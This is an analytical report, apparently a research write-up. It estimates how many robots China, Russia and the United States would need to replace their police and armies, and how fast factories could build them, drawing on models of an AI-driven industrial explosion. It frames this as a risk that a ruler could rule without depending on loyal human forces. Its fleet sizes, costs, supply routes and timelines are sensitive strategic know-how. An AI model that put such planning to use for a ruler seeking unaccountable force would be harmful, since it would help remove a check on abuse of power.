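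It is less clear whether processors would run short. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an economic study by Damon Binder, disagree. One expects advanced chips to be the main obstacle to rapid growth, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Another replies that only the most advanced chips are hard to make in larger numbers. Robots may be able to use simpler chips. Robot chip designers now focus less on raw speed and more on how well sensing, computing and control work together on little power, according to DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (2026).

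Export controls on magnets could also interrupt chip production at TSMC, which is looking for chipmaking machines without Chinese magnets (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*).

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the factories. If robots could do that work, each new batch could help build the next, and the number of human workers would no longer limit growth.

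Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, uses two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots might double. Both methods assume today's machines and unlimited cheap AI to control them.

1. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (The note says billions, evidently a slip.) If all that value went into more buildings and machines, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might speed this up two to four times, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.
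2. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, could do $240,000 worth of work. At a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. New factories add to the cost, which stretches the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

Both methods rest on rough guesses, and the note is inconsistent, giving "a few years" in one place and about one year in others. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

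However, the money to build more robots doesn't have to come from what existing robots earn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that outside investors would invest so heavily in such a profitable business that, at first, only the speed of construction would limit its growth. A ruler who wanted a robot army could pay for it with taxes.

### Binder's model of an automated economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses American government data on 402 industries and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

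The method, called input-output analysis, starts from a table that records what every industry buys from every other. One column might list the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry needs and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by a couple of percentage points.

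Imagine an economy with a single industry. Each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of worn-out equipment, which leaves 50 cents to invest. If it takes 80 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the economy can grow by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5% a year. With continuous growth at that rate, output doubles in about 1.1 years. These numbers are invented, but Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once:

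x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces, A is what the industries buy from one another, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment needed per unit of output. Binder solves for the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate, g. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g.

Full automation is a strong assumption, because it means that robots and AI do all the work in every industry the growing economy needs, including construction, mining and repairs. In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it works around the clock. The number of computer chips needed to replace a person is also a guess, and the highest plausible number is 10,000 times the lowest. On the other hand, Binder assumes no further inventions and keeps the production methods of 2017.

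*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* shows how the result changes as Binder adds complications.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, factories keep today's hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Factories also run at emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder, power is renewable and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
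| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast output could grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in just over two years at today's factory hours, because producing steel, machinery, buildings and power takes far more of the economy's resources than producing robots does.

Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder redesigns production for cheap robot labour and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from leaving out offices, and some from going back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, so its methods make sense when robot labour is cheap.

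### Why total output would still take years to double

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Factories that make machine tools are a small part of the economy, so they would have to grow before other industries could.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this change in a simplified economy of 71 industries, assuming consumption stays at today's level. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because power plants need a lot of equipment and the sector is already large. Binder uses utilities as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy. Utility output doubles in 2.4 years if all factories run day and night, and in 4.3 years at today's hours. With construction delays and ordinary saving, the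 first doubling takes four or five years even if factories run day and night, and the second takes about two more.

A shortage of money would delay this, but less than proportionally. In a simpler version of the model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of the economy's output into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

In the model, about 20 million robots are at work four years after full automation begins, if factories run day and night. Binder finds this broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's range of 5–15 million humanoids a year. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is loose because Binder's figure is the total number of robots in use, while Denain and Rivière's is one year's output. Binder also counts time from when robots can do every job, whereas Denain and Rivière count from the end of 2027.

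### Where the estimates conflict

Todd's estimate of 840 million robots a year is about 80 to 170 times Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5–10 million. Using weight instead of floor space accounts for a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of four to eight comes mainly from Todd's assumptions that the whole car industry converts and that makers of reducers, magnets and memory all keep up. Todd also allows up to five years for the conversion, while Denain and Rivière allow three. Denain and Rivière's estimate is the better guide for a security fleet, because the supply of reducers and new factories would limit output long before the supply of steel did.

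Todd and Binder disagree about how much converting old factories would help. Todd thinks scaling up robot production would take five years with conversion and perhaps decades without it, but in Binder's model conversion brings the first doubling forward by at most a few months. Binder holds consumption at today's level, so most factories must keep making consumer goods, and houses and shops are of little use for building machines. Todd assumes that robot production can displace car production. A ruler who stopped car production could get robots sooner than Binder's model suggests, but the public would notice the lack of new cars.

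Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and factories could copy themselves in one year once automation is complete, and Binder gets about the same rate for that stage. Binder's total of four or five years is longer because it includes the time today's economy needs to reach full automation.

Binder and Denain disagree more seriously about parts. Binder's 71-industry model groups reducers, a kind of gearbox, with all other machinery, so it can't show a shortage of them. Binder concedes that the model could miss a chip shortage for the same reason. Denain and Rivière's method finds such shortages but leaves out what robots could do to relieve them.

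The model also does not show that full automation will happen. According to an introduction to Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is.

Production of a single product can grow faster than the economy for years by taking materials and workers from other industries, as warplane production did in the 1940s. Ten million robots at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, or about 1% of what the United States produces in a year. A government could therefore build millions of security robots without waiting for the whole economy to double.

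The first robots off the line might still shorten the work somewhat by helping to make the rest, since software that lets a robot handcuff a struggling suspect could probably also let it fit a gearbox. They would be most useful where workers are scarce or unwilling. But they couldn't speed up the first year or two much, because the factories and most of the robots wouldn't exist yet.

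## Fleet estimates for the three countries

Taking over ordinary policing would require roughly 5 million machines in China, 2.1 million in Russia and 1.8 million in the United States. This assumes that five machines do the work of one officer on duty and that each machine is available half the time. Under other reasonable assumptions, the fleets would be a fifth as large or two and a half times as large. Building China's fleet entirely from humanoids would take about 4 to 14 years, depending mostly on how fast output grows, whereas the world's factories already make 5 million drones in four months.

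### Earlier attempts at a number

No published estimate seems to give both a fleet size and a build time for replacing a country's police and army with robots. The closest estimates are for related questions.

*Near-Term Risk*, a post from about 2013 on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a tyrant with an army of combat drones could seize power without risking a mutiny. One commenter guessed that building such an army would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had (171,700). The commenter put the total, about 270,000 people, at 0.22% of the number of American soldiers, then doubled it to 0.44% to allow for maintenance and logistics.

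A critic noticed that the participant had divided by 120 million "soldiers", which was the number of Americans fit for military service. The armed forces had only a few million people. The critic suggested 5% instead of 0.22%, and even that looks low. The 270,000 builders equal about 21% of the 1.3 million Americans now on active duty, or 41% after the doubling. The participant replied that 120 million people might defend the country against the robots, which is a fair but different comparison.

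The participant's number of builders may have been close. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers could make 10 million humanoids a year, not counting suppliers' staff. But the participant never estimated how many robots the army would contain.

Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* estimates the number of machines needed to kill people, not to control them. It assumes one self-destructing drone per person, ignores all defences and puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. A ruler who wants people alive and working needs machines that can do much more than explode, but can reuse them.

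General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, suggested a future army of 120,000, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?", according to The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*. This would mean a replacement ratio of one if each robot took one soldier's place, but Carter was plainly guessing.

Two other works compare robots with security forces without estimating a fleet. Vermeer and colleagues show that the world's robots far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff, to illustrate how hijacked robots could overwhelm officials. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a country with millions of robot workers already has a reserve army, though it concedes that the robots would need weapons, tougher bodies and secure communications.

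The estimates below are therefore new calculations. They combine the headcounts, working hours and production figures from the earlier sections and assume that the software exists.

### Three fleets for the police

The three replacement ratios used here represent an optimistic case, a middle case and a crisis.

- A ratio of 0.4 means that one machine does the work of a filled post and is available half the time. It would have to be about as versatile as an officer.
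- A ratio of 2 means that each post takes five machines.
- A ratio of 5 means that the machines match every employee at once, with 2.5 of them working per person. That is fewer than five because in a riot most officers do similar work, so fewer specialised machines sit idle.

| Police and paramilitary forces | People | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, without auxiliary police | 2.5 million | 1 million | 5 million | 12.5 million |
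| China, with auxiliary police | 3.7 million | 1.5 million | 7.4 million | 18.5 million |
| Russia | 1.07 million | 430,000 | 2.1 million | 5.3 million |
| United States | 900,000 | 360,000 | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |

The calculations below use a round figure of 2.5 million people, which excludes China's auxiliaries, although there is a good case for counting them. Including them would make the fleet almost 50% larger but would add only about seven months to the build time if output doubles every year.

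The middle fleet could also handle a fairly large crisis. If 90% of China's 5 million machines could work at once for a few hours, those 4.5 million would match 1.8 million officers, or 72% of the force, at 2.5 machines per officer. A ruler who could move machines between provinces might never need a fleet of 12.5 million.

The need for human supervisors could cancel much of the saving in personnel. At 50% availability, 2.5 million of China's machines would be working at any moment. With one supervisor for every ten machines, 250,000 people would have to be on duty, which means employing about 1.25 million, half as many as the force the machines replaced. With one supervisor for every hundred machines, the number employed falls to 125,000.

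A ruler might accept that. A comment on the Duck of Minerva article points out that there could be fewer riot robot operators than riot police, and that they could work in a few central places and leave digital records of everything they do. A few armed loyalists could then watch many unarmed operators.

### Adding the armies

For soldiers, only the ratio of 5 machines per soldier seems safe, since an army in the field is available day and night. Mick Ryan's forecast for an Australian battlegroup also implies about three to six.

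| Country | Full-time soldiers | Machines for the army | Machines for all security forces at ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.04 million | 10.2 million | 22.7 million |
| Russia | 1.5 million | 7.5 million | 12.8 million |
| United States | 1.3 million | 6.5 million | 11 million |

The army figures are much less reliable than the police figures because they are calculated the same way for a submarine's crew as for an infantry platoon, and because the 1.5 million soldiers used for Russia is a legal maximum. If China replaced only the 965,000 people in its ground army, it would need 4.8 million machines instead of 10.2 million.

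Ukraine's plans are far smaller. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, wants cheap, humanoid-like robots to carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that he thinks tens of thousands are needed. They would take over only the deadliest jobs in an army of more than 800,000 people.

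### How growth sets the date

Suppose China wants 5 million humanoids, factories now make 50,000 a year, and the state gets all of them. The table leaves out losses.

| Output doubles every | Years to build 5 million | Finished in | Yearly output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 2126 | 50,000 |
| 3 years | 13.8 | 2040 | 1.2 million |
| 1 year | 6.1 | Early 2033 | 3.5 million |
| 6 months | 3.6 | Mid-2030 | 7 million |

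The three-year doubling time in the table is slow for a product that a government badly wants. Todd notes that many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year, which means doubling about every 2.6 years, and treats that rate as a lower bound.

The growth in the six-month row is fast but not absurd. Output would have to double every six or seven months from now to reach Denain and Rivière's plausible range of 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and every eight to ten months to reach their "clearly achievable" range of 1.5–3 million.

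Their scenario starts from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If output grew smoothly to the levels they give, factories would build between about 2 million and 7.5 million humanoids in three years. The total would be lower if companies spent most of 2028 building factories. China could have its 5 million by about the end of 2030 if everything went well, or a year or two later if growth only reached the "clearly achievable" level. Both dates assume that China gets every robot built.

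Civilian demand delays the fleet less than one might expect. If civilian customers take half the output, the delay is at most the time output takes to double. If they take 90% and output doubles every year, the fleet takes 9.4 years to build instead of 6.1.

Today's humanoids may also be the wrong starting point. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate why humanoids aren't yet useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, millions of suitable bodies might already exist when good software arrives, and a ruler could have a fleet almost at once.

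Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, and that they break down too often. On that view, the 50,000 humanoids made this year hardly count, and the wait should be counted from the first prototype with roughly human abilities. Lee expects going from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots to take another 10 to 20 years. A police fleet needs far fewer. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would pass 5 million a little over four years before it reached 100 million, so Lee's estimate implies that reaching 5 million would take very roughly 6 to 16 years after the prototype.

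I find Lee's point about durability persuasive for police work, because a robot that wrestles with suspects will wear out faster than one that greets shoppers.

### The type of machine matters most

The next table shows how long factories would need to make 5 million machines of each type at constant output. The last column includes only the machines that were considered potentially useful to a security force in earlier estimates.

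| Machine | If every machine counts | If only usable machines count |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 2 months | 15 years |
| Drones | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| Quadrupeds | 62 years | 185 years |
| Humanoids | 100 years | 250–500 years |

Drones are the only type that a government could get in such numbers within a year. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the total for wheeled robots is misleading. At the current growth rate, getting enough quadrupeds would take less than five years instead of 62.

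A mixed fleet would be finished sooner than an all-humanoid one. With two drones, a ground vehicle and two humanoids per post, China's 5 million machines would include 2 million drones, as many as factories now make in six or seven weeks. The 2 million humanoids would take 4.8 years if output doubled every year, about 16 months less than 5 million humanoids would take. Removing the drones would barely change the finishing date.

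The best way to get a fleet sooner may therefore be to redesign the work so that it needs fewer humanoids. A ruler could use drones and quadrupeds for patrols and keep a few trusted officers to make arrests. Armies might find this kind of redesign easier than police forces would. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026) predicts that the machines that fight will be quadrupeds, aircraft and boats, not humanoids.

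### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from one case and changes one input at a time. In the starting case, China replaces 2.5 million people doing routine work, with five humanoids per post and 50% availability. Output starts at 50,000 humanoids a year and doubles every year, and no robots are lost. Building the fleet takes 6.1 years.

| Input | Range | Build time in years | Longest time ÷ shortest |
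|---|---|---|---|
| Type of machine | Drones or humanoids | 0.3–6.1 | 22 |
| Doubling time | 6 months to 3 years | 3.6–13.8 | 3.9 |
| Machines per post | 1 to 10 | 3.9–7.1 | 1.8 |
| Starting output | 64,000 to 10,000 a year | 5.8–8.4 | 1.5 |
| Staff on duty | Routine shifts or everyone at once | 6.1–8.4 | 1.4 |
| Availability | 90% to 25% | 5.3–7.1 | 1.3 |
| Headcount | 2.5 to 3.7 million | 6.1–6.7 | 1.1 |
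| Losses per year | None to 30% | 6.1–6.6 | 1.1 |

The ranking depends on the ranges, which are judgements, and on measuring the effect as a ratio. The doubling time has the largest effect when measured in years, at about ten.

Going from one machine per post to ten makes the fleet ten times as large and as expensive, but delays it by only 3.2 years. If output doubles every three years instead, the same change delays the fleet by about nine years, from 7.5 years to 16.7.

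More accurate police headcounts would barely improve the estimates. WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* cites official labour statistics showing fewer than 800,000 American police officers and detectives in 2023, while this report counts 770,000 state and local officers. Adding 30,000 officers to the American total would change the date by less than three weeks if output doubled every year. Testing how many robots it takes to arrest one unwilling person would be more useful than a more accurate headcount.

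### Keeping the fleet at full size

If machines again last five years and another 10% are lost early each year, maintaining the middle-estimate fleets would take 1.5 million new machines a year in China, 640,000 in Russia and 540,000 in the United States.

Factories that had just built the fleet could easily maintain it. In the one-year case, they would be making 3.5 million humanoids a year by the end, more than twice what China would need for replacements. Finding a use for the spare capacity might be harder.

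The five-year life is optimistic for today's humanoids. Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. If a robot lasted one year, China would need at least 5 million new machines a year to maintain its fleet.

An army at war would need far more. Ground robots near the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four, according to a commander quoted in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026). If an army kept 100,000 robots running 18 missions a month each, and each robot lasted four missions, it would lose 450,000 robots a month, or 5.4 million a year. That is more than the middle estimate for China's entire police fleet.

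### Could governments afford it?

Robot prices vary so much that the cost of a fleet is very uncertain. Fedorov wants to pay $10,000 to $20,000 per robot. Binder assumes $30,000 in a model of an automated economy. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two Spot robot dogs, including add-ons, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). The table's budgets are approximate recent government spending on police and internal security, converted at market exchange rates.

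| Country | Middle fleet | Cost at $10,000 each | At $30,000 | At $250,000 | Yearly security budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 million | $50 billion | $150 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $210 billion |
| Russia | 2.1 million | $21 billion | $64 billion | $530 billion | About $50 billion |
| United States | 1.8 million | $18 billion | $54 billion | $450 billion | About $200 billion |

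If each robot cost $30,000 and the spending were spread over six years, the fleet would take about 12% of China's security budget each year, 21% of Russia's and 5% of the United States'. An American fleet might cost more, because the parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one, according to RUSI. Even at triple the price, it would take about 14% of the US budget.

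Replacing 30% of the machines each year would cost $45 billion in China, $16 billion in the United States and $19 billion in Russia, where it would take almost two-fifths of the security budget. That is $18,000 a year for each employee the machines replace, before electricity and repairs. An American officer costs far more than that, but a junior Russian officer or an auxiliary in a Chinese city is probably paid less. A Russian or Chinese ruler would be paying for obedience and might not save any money.

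At $250,000 per robot, Russia's fleet would cost more than ten years of its security budget, so Russia could not realistically buy it. But the price would probably fall if Russia ordered millions of robots, since a basic Chinese quadruped already costs $1,600.

At $30,000 each, machines for the Chinese army would add about $300 billion, slightly more than China's official annual defence budget.

### Who could get the machines

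The American and Russian fleets are smaller than China's, but they could easily take longer to build. The next table again assumes that the whole middle fleet consists of humanoids. China starts with 50,000 humanoids a year, and Russia buys a tenth as many from China. The United States has two cases. The first starts with about 2,000 a year, roughly what all non-Chinese makers shipped in early 2026. The second starts with 50,000, which is what Tesla would make if it reached the 1,000 a week it hopes for.

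| Country | Starting supply per year | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50,000 | 3.6 years | 6.1 years | 13.8 years |
| Russia | 5,000 | 4.6 years | 8.2 years | 19.9 years |
| United States, low | 2,000 | 5.1 years | 9.3 years | 23.1 years |
| United States, high | 50,000 | 2.8 years | 4.7 years | 9.7 years |

China has by far the easiest access to robots, since its companies make nearly all humanoids and most of their parts. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as the United States, according to RUSI. The government also has official channels for turning commercial technology firms, including Unitree, into army suppliers.

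RUSI also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year "on command". That seems far too high for the near future, since Denain and Rivière consider a billion a year very hard for the whole world to reach even by the end of 2030.

Russia would need China's permission to acquire a robot force. It already needs Chinese components for its drones, and it has no large humanoid maker. Beijing could use its new export licences to slow the build-up, refuse spare parts or ask for something in return. A Russian ruler who replaced the police with Chinese machines would no longer need to fear a mutiny, but would depend on a foreign government for parts and perhaps software updates.

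The United States itself restricts Chinese machines. Besides the ban on Chinese robots, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025. These limits protect American robot makers and reduce the risk of Chinese sabotage, but they cut the government off from the largest supply. American drone makers haven't filled the gap yet. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative but had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026, according to RUSI.

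An American president who wanted a robot force quickly might be able to lift the import limits, but China could still refuse to export. The American date therefore depends largely on whether Tesla and its rivals can get magnets and make working robots in large numbers. If output doubles every year, the low and high American cases are 4.6 years apart.
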